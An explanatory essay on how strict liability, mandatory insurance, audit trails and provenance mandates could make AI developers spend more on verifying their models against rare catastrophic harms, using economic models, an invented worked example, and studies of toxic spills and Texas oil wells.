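# Strict liability, mandatory insurance, audit trails and provenance mandates: making AI developers bear the cost of rare, severe failures

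## What the four instruments are and why developers may spend too little on checking

Strict liability, mandatory insurance, compulsory audit trails and compulsory marks of origin are legal instruments for making the firms behind a risky technology pay for the harm it does, or at least for showing who should pay. In artificial intelligence they matter most for tail risk, the risk of rare events whose harm is very large compared with ordinary losses. A model that helps someone shut down a power grid causes harm on that scale, while a chatbot that promises a customer the wrong refund causes an ordinary loss.

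All four instruments bear on how much a firm spends on testing, monitoring and reviewing what its AI systems do. This is usually called verification spending.

### One more month of testing

Suppose a firm has finished training a model and can either release it now or test it for another month. The extra month would cost the firm salaries, computing time, and delayed revenue, but it would lower the chance of a serious accident. The firm would get part of that benefit, because an accident would damage its reputation and perhaps its own systems. But if the victims would mostly be outsiders, such as the patients of a hospital whose network an attacker broke into with the model's help, the firm would bear their losses only if somebody could make it pay. Otherwise, the extra month can look like a waste of money to the firm even when it would save the public many times its cost.

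An externality is a cost that one party causes and another bears. The party that causes the cost internalises it by bearing it instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that can produce intimate images of people without their consent. The people in the images suffer psychological and social damage, but this damage is not included in the cost of developing the product. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a similar gap for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Firms that deploy agents without checking their work save money immediately, while the costs arrive later and fall largely on others. Their argument comes from a theoretical model, which explains why the gap should exist but does not establish its size.

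The developer trains the model, and the deployer uses it in a product or business. For example, a bank that runs its customer service on another company's model is a deployer. Sometimes one firm is both. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reviews earlier economic work and reports that developers can usually prevent accidents most cheaply. Deployers can help, but less so as models act more independently or as the developer knows more about the model than its customers do. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), holding the developer liable raises safety spending directly but also lowers profits for every firm in the chain, which leaves less money for safety. Which effect is larger depends on the nature of the safety-related costs.

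Who gets hurt matters just as much. In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field, the economist Steven Shavell (2005) contrasts a water heater that bursts in its buyer's house with a company truck that damages a passer-by's car. People who know that a heater is dangerous will pay less for it, so its maker has a reason to improve it even if no court gets involved. But if buyers know only the average risk of all heaters and cannot tell one brand from another, a careful maker cannot charge more, and in Shavell's model no maker spends anything on care unless the law intervenes. The owner of the damaged car buys nothing from the company, so cannot pressure it by paying less.

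Much like the heater's buyer, business customers of AI firms can change supplier or bargain over terms. However, *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI tools that give legal help, finds that providers often use those terms to limit their liability. Most of the harm from a blackout or an epidemic would fall on strangers who have signed no contract.

### Why the bill may never arrive

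Victims can already sue in many cases, so a firm expects to pay for some of the harm it causes. Its expected payment is the chance of an accident, times the chance that someone can make it pay, times the amount that person can collect. This is less than the expected harm because the harm can be hard to trace to the firm, the claim can be hard to prove, and the firm may not have enough money to pay in full. Competition gives firms a further reason to hurry.

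A victim who sues must first trace the harm to its source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. This is partly because of how courts treat doubt about who caused a loss. Traditionally, as Shavell explains, a defendant pays only if the probability that it caused the loss is above 50 per cent. If four companies' models are equally likely to have written the code used in an attack, the probability for each is only 25 per cent, so no developer pays. A developer that foresees this has no financial motive to prevent such attacks. Courts have sometimes avoided this problem by dividing damages in proportion to each party's likelihood of being the cause, but this is the exception. Small losses spread over many people are a separate problem, because victims usually won't sue when a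 lawsuit would cost more than they lost.

Even when the source is known, carelessness may be hard to prove. Under negligence, the most common rule in accident law, a defendant has to pay only if they took less care than the law requires, for example by running a red light and hitting a cyclist. To apply this rule to an AI developer, a court has to decide how much testing would have been enough and then find out how much the firm did. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that negligence depends on whether the firm could have foreseen the harm, and AI agents may cause harm in ways that are hard to predict. A developer could also argue that it followed accepted professional practice, or that a user who jailbroke the model (tricked it into ignoring its safety rules) broke the chain of causation. The paper would allow this last defence only when the jailbreak was sophisticated, so that firms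 with weak protections could not use it.

A subtler weakness of the negligence rule is that a court can only demand precautions it can observe and judge. Shavell (2008), in the dictionary entry *liability for accidents*, mentions research and development as something that would be difficult to write into a standard of care. The same is probably true of much verification work. Years later, a judge may have little evidence of whether a team followed up a strange test result or let it go because the launch was near.

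Uncertainty about negligence can also make firms take too much care. If courts sometimes misjudge how careful a defendant was, a firm may take extra precautions to avoid being wrongly found negligent. Shavell derives this result for errors that are not too widely scattered, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* warns of excessive caution where a technology is new and poorly understood. Difficulty of proof therefore shows that AI developers test too little only where it mostly lets careless firms escape liability, and the foreseeability and jailbreak defences make that more likely.

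A firm's ability to pay sets a harder limit on what liability can do. A judgment-proof firm owns too little to pay the damages a court could award, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. Many providers of AI legal services are start-ups with little money, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) stresses that large firms can be judgment-proof too, because what counts is the size of the harm relative to the firm. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimated $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina and an estimated $16 trillion cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. A very rich company might conceivably survive a bill near the lower figure, but no company could pay the higher one. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt a firm, any further harm adds nothing to what the firm pays.

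Friedman proposes making the other leading AI firms cover whatever the responsible firm cannot pay, so that each has a reason to watch its rivals. He concedes that this would achieve little if courts rarely held the responsible firm liable. Likewise, any measure that only increases the money available does nothing for victims who cannot show who harmed them.

Competition makes checking more expensive, because a month's delay costs a developer more when a rival may release its model in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the loss of market share to less cautious competitors among the risks of longer testing. Friedman compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm cuts corners because it expects the others to do so, even if all of them would prefer to go slower. He quotes Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, who said he held back on humanoid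 robots until he concluded they were coming whether he took part or not. Trout adds that the developers that get furthest ahead are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. Still, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how effective these are in the long run.

### What each instrument does

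**Strict liability** is a duty to pay for harm caused, whether or not the defendant was careless. A demolition company that cracks a neighbour's wall with explosives pays for the wall, however carefully it placed the charges. The victim still has to show that the company caused the damage, but not that it took too little care. The firm then weighs every precaution against the harm it might prevent, including precautions no court could observe. It also has to consider how much of the activity to undertake. Under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, so it may expand a dangerous business too far.

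Even under strict liability, a firm can't pay more than it owns. The law can also limit payment through a liability cap, which sets the most a responsible party must pay for one accident. Trout proposes strict liability with a cap for catastrophic AI accidents. He reasons that bankruptcy limits payment in any case, so a cap well above what the developer owns, combined with compulsory insurance, would leave more money for victims than liability with no legal limit.

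**Mandatory insurance** already applies to drivers in many countries, who must be covered for injuries they might cause to others. Besides compensating victims, it makes a judgment-proof firm pay regularly for losses it would otherwise have left to others. Such a firm has little reason to buy full cover voluntarily, since it would be paying for protection against damages it could never have paid anyway. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes the effect of mandatory insurance as drawing the expected losses forward and spreading them over time.

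Whether the premium makes the firm more careful depends on how the insurer sets it. A risk-based premium falls when the insured party reduces its risk, as when a driver pays less after years without an accident. A flat premium does not change with the insured party's behavior, so it can lead to moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else pays for the loss. Shavell therefore supports compulsory insurance mainly where insurers can see what precautions their customers take. Where they cannot, a mandate may reduce care, and banning the insurance could work better. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance altogether, and some American jurisdictions still bar cover for punitive damages, which are payments above the harm itself. Moral hazard can also arise without insurance because, as Friedman points out, a firm that cannot pay for a disaster is already taking risks at the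 public's expense.

An **audit trail** is a record, made as events happen and protected against alteration, of what a system did and on whose authority. A bank keeps one when it logs each transfer with the time and the name of the employee who approved it. An AI agent's audit trail would show which instructions it received, which tools it used and who had given it permission. Such a record doesn't make anyone pay, but it can help a victim prove what happened and a careful firm defend itself. Catalini and colleagues argue that regulators should require standard incident reports and auditable records of what AI systems do, because insurers cannot price extreme risks without them.

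A **provenance mandate** is a legal duty to attach evidence of origin to an output, showing which system or person produced it. A simple version applies to eggs in the European Union, which carry a printed code for the farm they came from. An AI company might hide a mark in the images its model makes, or add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that no longer matches the file if someone changes it. These methods help trace an output, but they don't show whether it is true or safe.

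### Why the state does not simply set the rules

A government could instead tell developers what tests to run. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations for choosing between the two approaches: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

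The state's limited knowledge is usually a reason to prefer liability to regulation. Shavell explains in the later survey that the state has to know what precautions cost and how well they work to write a good rule, but under strict liability it only has to measure the harm afterward and can leave the choice of precautions to the firm. AI developers know far more about their models than officials do, and the technology changes quickly. Friedman gives the example of a rule requiring safety audits only for models above a fixed size, which would miss dangerous models once developers learned to build them smaller.

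Regulation has an advantage over liability where firms could not pay for the harm they cause or might escape being sued. A testing rule, if enforced, binds poor firms as well as rich ones and applies before anyone is hurt. Regulation also helps where victims do not know they have been harmed. Shavell's example is people who breathe in an invisible, odourless carcinogen. They cannot sue over something they have not noticed, but a state inspector might detect it.

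Running costs are less clear. Liability costs nothing to administer until harm occurs, which saves money when accidents are rare. But cases are expensive once they begin. Several estimates that Shavell cites put the legal and other costs at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Inspection can be very cheap when the rule is simple, such as a minimum height for a factory chimney, but checking whether a company has tested an AI model properly is unlikely to be that simple.

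For these reasons, the 1984 paper concluded that liability should mainly govern typical private accidents, and that the law should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. Frontier AI fits neither group neatly, because its developers hold most of the knowledge but could not pay for the worst outcomes. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), found that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally an advantage. Compulsory insurance and compulsory records combine the two, because the state sets a requirement in advance but lets the developer decide which tests are worth paying for.

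## How each instrument changes the amount worth spending

A firm that chooses its own tests will keep adding them until the next one costs the firm more than it saves. Strict liability, mandatory insurance, audit trails and provenance mandates can all move that stopping point, though not always in the same direction. Catalini and colleagues describe the firm's choice in a short model that leaves out bankruptcy, which Shavell's work on judgment-proof firms covers in detail.

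### The deployer's choice

A bank might use AI agents to decide loan applications. Some decisions cost more to check than others, for example because nobody will know for years whether the borrower can repay. The bank sets a ceiling, B, on what it will pay to check any one decision, and leaves those that would cost more unchecked. Its total spending on checks is C(B), and the share of the agents' work that it checks is s_v(B). Both rise as the ceiling rises.

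Three other quantities determine what unchecked work costs the bank. L_a is the amount of work the agents do. τ is their alignment, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely they do what people intended. ℓ is the bank's cost for each unit of faulty work it failed to check, whether through damages, insurance premiums or lost reputation.

The amount of faulty unchecked work is (1 − τ)(1 − s_v(B))L_a. If the agents handle 1,000 applications a day, the bank checks 60 per cent of them and τ is 0.9, that makes 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 40 applications. The bank chooses the ceiling that minimises its spending on checks plus its payments for faulty work:

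C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s_v(B))L_a

Raising the ceiling slightly adds C′(B) to the spending, where the mark ′ stands for the rate of change as B rises. It also lets the bank check a little more of the work, which saves ℓ(1 − τ)L_a s_v′(B). The bank should keep raising the ceiling while the saving is larger than the cost, so at the best ceiling, B*, the two are equal:

C′(B*) = ℓ(1 − τ)L_a s_v′(B*)

If ℓ rises, each extra check saves the bank more, so B* rises. The same happens if the bank gives more work to agents. Better alignment lowers B* because fewer unchecked decisions go wrong, so a bank that switches to a safer model can check less without being careless. If ℓ is zero, the bank has no reason to spend more than the minimum.

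This result assumes that the amount of work agents do is fixed. A bank that faces higher liability might also give its agents fewer decisions. That would reduce the harm, but it would also leave less to check, so the checking budget might hardly change. The model also charges the firm in proportion to its faulty work, with no limit on what it can pay. This suits a stream of bad loans better than a disaster that bankrupts the firm. Catalini and colleagues only sketch the result in a footnote, and leave the full formal treatment to a later version of their paper.

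### Whether all four instruments do the same job

According to Catalini and colleagues, strict liability, mandatory insurance, audit trails and provenance mandates "all serve the exact same structural function". They mean that each makes firms bear tail risk they would otherwise pass on to others, so firms choose to spend more on checks. In the equation, all four would increase ℓ.

However, Proposition 4 of the same paper separates the effects of liability and observability (how easily people can see what a system did). Liability raises B, the most a firm will pay for a check, while observability lowers the check's price. In the model, this price is an expert's wage multiplied by the delay before anyone can tell whether the work was good, divided by the stock of human experience. A detailed record shortens the delay because a reviewer can find a mistake in the log instead of waiting for a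 customer to complain.

Suppose reviewing one loan decision costs $150, but the most worth spending on it is $100. Greater liability might raise that limit to $160, or a good record might cut the cost of the review to $90. The bank would check the decision in either case, paying $150 in the first and $90 in the second. A law that succeeded entirely through better records could therefore reduce the bank's spending per check.

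Provenance, as the paper discusses it, also fits better as a way to make checks cheaper than as a form of liability. Signed evidence of which model, tools and data produced an output lowers the cost of verifying its origin. Catalini and colleagues add that buyers should pay more for work whose origin they can confirm, which gives firms a reason to mark their output even if nobody could sue them. But this incentive works only where the buyer cares about the risk, so it does little for third parties.

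The claim of a single function is still partly right, because records can also increase ℓ by helping victims prove their case. An audit trail can therefore raise a firm's spending by making the firm more likely to pay damages, and lower it by making each check cheaper. If nobody can sue, the audit trail only makes checks cheaper, and the firm has little reason to run them.

The paper also considers checks that help the whole industry, since rivals may learn from one firm's better testing tool. Catalini and colleagues model a continuum of firms (infinitely many tiny ones) whose combined effort makes checking easier for everyone. They conclude that firms make too little effort if they bear only part of the harm, and the right amount if they bear all of it.

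The paper's formula would hold only if every firm were liable for its effort's effect on harm across the whole industry. In a continuum of firms, no single firm's effort can change the total, so a firm that pays only for its own share of the harm gains nothing by contributing to the common effort, even if it pays for that share in full. With ten equal firms, each would count only a tenth of the benefit. Ordinary liability can make a firm check its own agents, but it gives the firm little reason to pay for research that mostly protects other firms' victims. The paper's separate proposal to treat verification infrastructure as a public good fits that problem better.

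### An invented example

To see how much difference each instrument could make, we can replace ℓ with two more concrete quantities, the chance q that the firm has to pay and the maximum amount L that victims can collect. All the numbers in this example are invented.

A developer's model could cause one kind of accident, with harm of $50 billion. If the developer does no checking, the chance of the accident is 2 per cent a year. If it spends v million dollars a year on checking, the chance falls to 2% · e^(−v/100). The first $100 million lowers the risk to about 0.74 per cent, and the next $100 million to about 0.27 per cent, so each extra dollar does less than the one before. The developer cares only about its average costs. With L in millions of dollars, it minimises

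v + 0.02 · e^(−v/100) · q · L

The cheapest choice is v* = 100 · ln(0.0002 · q · L), or zero if this is negative. Here 0.0002 is how much the first million dollars of checking lowers the yearly risk. That million is worth spending only if an accident would cost the firm more than $5 billion on average, because 0.0002 times $5 billion is $1 million.

Society bears the full $50 billion whoever pays it, so the best amount to spend on checking is $230 million a year. Further spending would cost more than the harm it prevented.

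| Situation | Chance of paying (q) | Most victims can collect (L) | Yearly spending | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | – | – | $230m | 0.20% |
| Starting point | 0.25 | $20bn | $0 | 2.00% |
| Strict liability | 0.6 | $20bn | $88m | 0.83% |
| Strict liability and risk-based insurance for the full harm | 0.6 | $50bn | $179m | 0.33% |
| Strict liability, risk-based insurance and records | 0.9 | $50bn | $220m | 0.22% |
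| Strict liability and flat-premium insurance for the full harm | 0.6 | $50bn | $0 | 2.00% |

Initially, the firm expects an accident to cost it $5 billion, a quarter of $20 billion and a tenth of the harm, and it does no checking. Strict liability raises the chance of paying to 60 per cent because victims no longer have to prove carelessness. Insurance makes the full $50 billion available, and records then raise the chance of paying to 90 per cent.

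Doubling the chance of payment, q, has the same effect as doubling the money available, L, because the example allows only one size of accident and the formula uses only the product of q and L. If smaller accidents could also happen, better proof would make the firm pay more often for accidents of every size, while extra insurance would matter only for accidents that cost more than the firm owned.

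If the chance of paying had started at 10 per cent, raising it to 24 per cent would have changed nothing, because the firm would still expect to pay less than the $5 billion threshold. A reform can thus more than double a firm's expected payment without making it any more careful. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, proves more generally that under strict liability, parties with very low assets take no care, and that above some level of assets, care increases with assets. The threshold depends on how effective the first bit of care is. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, assumes that it is extremely effective, so in that model anyone with any assets takes at least some care.

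Suppose that records also help engineers find faults, so that each dollar of checking does 50 per cent more. The exponent becomes −0.015v. The firm in the row with records would cut its spending from $220 million to about $173.5 million, yet the yearly risk would fall from 0.22 to 0.15 per cent. The best amount for society would also fall, to about $181 million. A regulator who looked only at budgets would conclude that the records had made the firm less safe. At the starting point, the same improvement would raise spending from zero to $27 million, because the first dollars of checking would now be worth paying for. Spending is therefore a poor measure of success unless the regulator also knows how much it reduces the risk.

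### When negligence works better than strict liability

Strict liability looks stronger than negligence in the table because it makes the firm more likely to have to pay. But if that likelihood is the same under both rules, a firm that could not pay in full can take more care under negligence than under strict liability.

If courts always identify the responsible firm and require it to spend $230 million a year on checking, a firm that meets this standard pays no damages after an accident. A firm that falls short can lose all of its $20 billion. Its cheapest way to ignore the standard is to spend $139 million a year on checking and pay an average of $100 million a year in damages. That totals $239 million, so meeting the standard saves the firm $9 million a year.

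Under strict liability, the same firm would stop spending at $139 million. Further checking would lower its chance of paying but never remove it, and the firm counts only $20 billion of the $50 billion in harm. Shavell (1986) explains the difference this way and shows that, under negligence, some parties take the full efficient level of care even though they own less than the harm they could cause.

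The advantage disappears if the chance of the firm paying damages falls below about 92 per cent. At 90 per cent, ignoring the standard costs the firm $128 million in checking and $100 million in expected damages. The total of $228 million is just below the cost of meeting the standard, so the firm cuts its checking to $128 million, the same amount it would choose under strict liability.

In real cases, the chance of paying is likely to be lower under negligence than under strict liability, because carelessness is hard to prove. At the example's starting point of 25 per cent, the firm would ignore the negligence standard and do no checking, whereas strict liability at 60 per cent would lead it to spend $88 million on checking. Negligence is the better rule for this firm only if courts can almost always trace the harm and judge the testing.

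Records make both tasks easier. Risk-based insurance for the full harm would also make ignoring the standard much more expensive. If the whole $50 billion were available, the firm would meet the standard as long as the chance of paying was above about 37 per cent.

Economists disagree about how general the advantage of negligence is. In Shavell's 1986 model, care takes effort but does not reduce the money victims can collect. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, concludes that the ranking reverses when care costs money, as testing an AI model does. In the invented example, the checking budget is only about 1 per cent of what the firm owns, so deducting it from the amount available to victims changes spending under strict liability by less than $1 million. Negligence still produces more care when courts always find the firm. The deduction could matter more for a start-up that spends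 much of its capital on testing.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, model both monetary and non-monetary care. In one of the cases they study, negligence can leave society better off than strict liability, worse off, or no different. One cannot say which rule a judgment-proof firm will respond to more without knowing what a precaution costs and how it works.

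### What the insurer has to see

Insurance raises spending to $179 million in the example only because the premium falls when the firm does more checking. If the insurer cannot see the firm's checks and so charges a flat premium, it has to guess how risky the firm is. If it assumes that the firm does no checking, it charges 2 per cent of 0.6 times $50 billion, or $600 million a year. The firm pays this whatever it does, and the insurer covers any damages, so the firm has no financial reason to do the checking that the insurer assumed it would not do.

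This is worse than having no insurance, because under strict liability alone the firm would spend $88 million to protect its own $20 billion. Shavell finds the same for compulsory full cover in general. Customers take the efficient amount of care if insurers can observe it, and none if they can't. In his example, an electric utility with $200 million must buy a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant. If more frequent inspections wouldn't lower its premium or affect its cover, the utility may decide not to pay for them. Without the policy, it would at least have its own $200 million at stake.

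A flat premium can still affect whether a firm enters a dangerous business. The developer in the example would not release its model if it expected to earn less than the $600 million premium. With a risk-based premium, it would pay about $100 million for insurance and $179 million for checking, or $279 million in total. Some firms that could operate fairly safely under a risk-based premium would therefore close under a flat one, and the firms that stayed would stop checking.

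The firm would not buy even the risk-based policy voluntarily. Without insurance, checking and expected damages under strict liability would cost it about $188 million a year, $91 million less than with the policy. The difference arises because most of the cover is for damages above the firm's assets. In Shavell's example of someone who owns $30,000 and could cause $100,000 of harm, such damages account for seven-tenths of the premium.

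An insurer can check some precautions more easily than others. Shavell contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can often verify cheaply, with behaviour such as how well a company trains its staff. An AI insurer could probably confirm that a developer had installed a monitoring system, but would have more trouble finding out whether engineers took its warnings seriously.

Some parts of an AI system are much easier to observe than others. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) studies one of them, the threshold score above which software flags a case. In breast cancer screening, a low threshold catches more cancers but sends more healthy patients for further tests. A missed cancer can lead to a malpractice payment of about $1 million, while a false alarm costs about $1,200 in follow-up care. The threshold with the fewest errors can therefore be a poor choice for a firm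 worried about its largest losses.

The proposed insurance contract requires the firm to use the threshold that minimises tail risk, which Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki measure as the average loss in the worst cases. In their case study, choosing the threshold for accuracy instead raises tail risk by 77 per cent in routine screening and 297 per cent in diagnostic use. Firms with badly chosen thresholds gain most from the contract, but a strict requirement can leave some firms worse off if their thresholds are already partly right.

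These figures come from a model that uses documented costs as inputs, not from contracts that firms have tried. They also assume that the insurer can observe and enforce the threshold, which is plausible when the threshold is a single number in a piece of software. A developer assessing whether its AI model could help someone attack a power grid has no comparable number to show an insurer.

An audit trail could narrow that gap. If it showed the insurer how much checking the developer did, the insurer could charge a risk-based premium instead of a flat one. In the example, spending would then rise from zero to $179 million, even if victims were no more likely to win their cases.

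### Requiring assets instead of insurance

A government could also ban firms from a dangerous activity unless they hold a minimum amount of assets. In his 2005 paper, Shavell compares this rule with compulsory insurance. A minimum asset requirement keeps out the firms that would take the least care and does not weaken the incentives of those that remain, but it may also exclude firms whose activity would be worthwhile.

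If the law required the invented developer to own $50 billion, it would have to close. Under strict liability alone, it would spend $88 million on checking and cause about $417 million of expected harm a year, for a total cost to society of roughly $504 million, compared with $330 million under the best amount of checking. But if the model brought benefits of $1 billion a year, society would still lose by closing the firm. For this reason, Shavell finds that the best asset requirement is always below the full harm.

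If insurers can observe how careful a firm is, the best insurance requirement does better than the best asset requirement, because a firm with too little money can buy cover and has a stronger reason to be careful. If they cannot, either rule may be better.

Shavell gives an example in which an asset requirement can work better than an insurance requirement. An accident causes harm of 100, and spending 2.49 on care lowers its probability from 15 to 10 per cent. People with assets of 50 take this care because it saves them 2.50 in expected payments, but people with assets of 20 do not, because it would save them only 1. An asset requirement of 50 excludes the poorer group. An insurance requirement high enough to exclude them would also force the richer group to buy cover. After paying the premium, the richer group would have less to lose, so care would save them less than 2.49.

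Paying the premium reduces what a person has at stake, even if an accident would bankrupt them with or without insurance. Shavell calls this effect premium-related moral hazard. His example depends on a premium that is large relative to people's assets and on care that is barely worth its cost. The effect may be very small for rare disasters and rich firms.

The statutes he examined mostly let a firm count its own assets towards the required amount. Under such a rule, the developer with $20 billion would need a policy for roughly $30 billion. Even with a flat premium of about $150 million a year, an accident would cost the firm everything it had left. It would therefore spend about $87 million on checking, almost as much as without insurance, and victims with a successful claim could collect the full $50 billion. By contrast, a policy covering the whole $50 billion at a flat premium would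 reduce spending on checking to zero.

This difference matters if insurers cannot yet judge AI risk well. Insuring the harm that a firm could not pay for barely reduces the care it takes, but insuring the harm it could pay for removes its reason to prevent the accident. An ordinary policy usually pays before the firm does, so the developer would lose nothing in a $25 billion accident. A policy that paid only after the firm's own money ran out would avoid this.

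Most of the 2005 analysis concerns individuals such as drivers, who may be unable to afford a premium even if they value driving highly. Shavell notes that firms may be able to borrow against their future profits. If they can, and if insurers can observe how much care they take, requiring cover for the full harm need not exclude any worthwhile business. He also finds that such requirements tend to do more harm than good when a firm's victims are its own customers, who can consider the danger before they buy. The argument for compulsory insurance is therefore stronger for AI accidents that hurt people other than the developer's customers.

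The best policy also depends on whether precautions make accidents less likely or less severe. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, change the 2005 model so that care reduces the size of an accident instead of its likelihood, and find that banning judgment-proof people from the activity can then be the best policy. For an AI developer, testing a model before release mainly affects whether an accident happens, while a system that shuts the model down quickly affects how severe it becomes.

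If a parent company or lender must pay the damages a firm cannot, it has a reason to insist on more care, but again only if it can see how careful the firm is. The same limit applies to Friedman's proposal to make leading AI firms cover one another's unpaid damages, since rivals may know little about each other's unpublished tests. Punitive damages for near misses would instead charge a firm before it causes harm that exceeds what it owns.

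All of these calculations hold the firm's assets fixed. Shavell points out that firms can raise more capital to meet a requirement, but can also shield assets from liability. A law that makes large firms pay more may therefore encourage them to leave the most dangerous work to small firms.

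## Toxic waste, oil wells and fuel tanks: when firms had to be able to pay

In 1973, the American company Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Allied agreed to sell the firm raw materials and buy the finished pesticide. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, emissions from the plant occasionally halted traffic nearby, and both companies illegally discharged the pesticide into the James River. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, which the firm never paid because it was by then worth $32.

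Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, cite this as a well-known example of a large company delegating dangerous work to a judgment-proof one. A single example can't show how common the practice is, or whether stricter liability encourages it. Some studies of American industry offer some evidence on both points, and others examine what happened when the law required small firms to show they could pay.

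### Small firms in dangerous trades

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause disease only many years after exposure, such as toxic substances in workplaces. The damages are large, so firms have a strong reason to avoid paying them, and the long delay gives them many ways to do so. For example, a firm can move the hazardous task into a separate small company, which may no longer exist when its workers fall ill.

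If firms do this, small companies should appear mainly in the most hazardous industries. Ringleb and Wiggins found that small manufacturers entered in especially large numbers where firms faced high potential liability for harm to workers' long-term health. Their *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* links this entry to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s.

This pattern is consistent with large firms shedding liability, but small companies also enter an industry when demand grows or when large manufacturers find it cheaper to buy parts than to make them. The evidence covers the number of firms, not the number of people hurt, so it doesn't show that shedding liability made the work more dangerous.

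### State liability laws and chemical spills

Alberini and Austin studied actual spills. The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters strictly liable for cleaning up the country's worst hazardous waste sites. Most states passed similar laws for less serious sites, but some of these laws held polluters liable only if they had been negligent. Twenty-seven states had strict liability in 1987 and forty had it by 1995, so Alberini and Austin could compare states with one another and over time. Because the federal law applied everywhere, they could measure only the additional effect of a state law.

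Alberini and Austin (1998), in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, used an EPA database to count spills of acids, ammonia, chlorine and several solvents at fixed sites. In their first results, states with strict liability generally had 30 to 70 per cent more spills than states with negligence rules and similar amounts of industry. Strict liability may have made firms less careful, or people in those states may have been more likely to report spills.

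The 1999 paper examines another explanation, that states adopted strict liability because they already had a spill problem. It measures harm by the number of people injured in spills each year. A simple comparison between states again makes strict liability look harmful, with more than twice as many injuries as under negligence. Comparing each state with itself over time reduces the difference to about 40 per cent.

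Alberini and Austin then estimated how likely each state was to have strict liability, based on its past spills, industries, residents' education and other characteristics. When they related injuries to this estimated likelihood instead of to the law itself, the result reversed, and strict liability was associated with about half as many injuries. States with more past spills and injuries had been more likely to adopt strict liability.

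This method works only if the characteristics used to predict the law have no separate effect on injuries. Past spills probably do have one, because a state with badly run plants one year is likely to have them the next, whatever its law. This flaw would tend to make strict liability look worse than it is, but other flaws could have the opposite effect. When Alberini and Austin looked only at states with strict liability, they found that injuries fell by about 10 per cent in the five years after its adoption, far less than a halving. In the published version of the study, also called *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002), they conclude that strict liability reduces both the frequency and the severity of spills. The finding that strict liability reduces harm is therefore more credible than any particular estimate of how much.

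The effect also depended on the size of the firm. In states with strict liability, a 1 per cent increase in the number of manufacturing plants with fewer than 20 employees was associated with about 1.2 per cent more injuries, while the number of larger plants made no clear difference. In negligence states, it was instead a 1 per cent increase in the number of larger plants that was associated with more injuries, about 1.7 per cent. Strict liability could produce this pattern by making large firms more careful, or by leading them to leave risky work to small ones.

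The 2002 version adds that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown under strict liability, and suggests that existing small firms may have specialised in riskier processes. Large companies may therefore not need to set up a new firm like Life Sciences if they can find a small supplier willing to do the dangerous work. But the number of employees at a plant is only a rough measure of what its owner can pay, because a rich corporation can own a plant with ten workers. The spill records rarely identified the responsible firm well enough to check for this.

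Alberini and Austin also had no data on which firms carried pollution insurance. They cite a 1987 government report in which insurers complained that strict liability had made such insurance harder to get, and industry representatives said it had made firms more careful. Both could be true, since a large chemical company can respond to liability by improving its plant, while a small one that can neither pay damages nor buy insurance may carry on as before.

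In a study of underground fuel tanks, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) find that small firms can also escape fines for past accidents by declaring bankruptcy, and that firms may ignore rules telling them to manage their risks. Insurance can lead to the right amount of care even where both fines and rules fail.

### Oil and gas wells in Texas

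An oil well can pollute long after it has stopped making money. If its owner doesn't seal it properly, oil, gas or salty water may leak into the groundwater. The owner has to pay for the sealing, which the industry calls plugging, when the well no longer brings in income. A small company can therefore earn money from a well for years and go bankrupt before paying for the clean-up.

In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring firms to buy private insurance to cover damages beyond their own assets, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the main study of the law. Insurers set premiums based on a company's ability to pay for environmental damage and its safety record. A driller with little money and a bad record therefore had to pay more to stay in business, when before it could have left much of the risk to the public.

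*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses the state's administrative records to compare how small and large producers responded to the new requirement. Large producers are the comparison group because they already had more to lose from an accident, so the requirement should have changed their incentives less. Small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

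Some high-cost production disappeared altogether. Boomhower points out that the social cost of this production may have exceeded its benefit. A well may be profitable only because its owner expects somebody else to pay for the pollution.

The law could have reduced pollution both by making small producers more careful and by moving production away from them. If careless firms sold their wells to careful ones, the industry would become cleaner even if no manager changed any practices. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* checks the results on firms leaving the industry in several ways and also examines how long firms survived and how many new ones entered.

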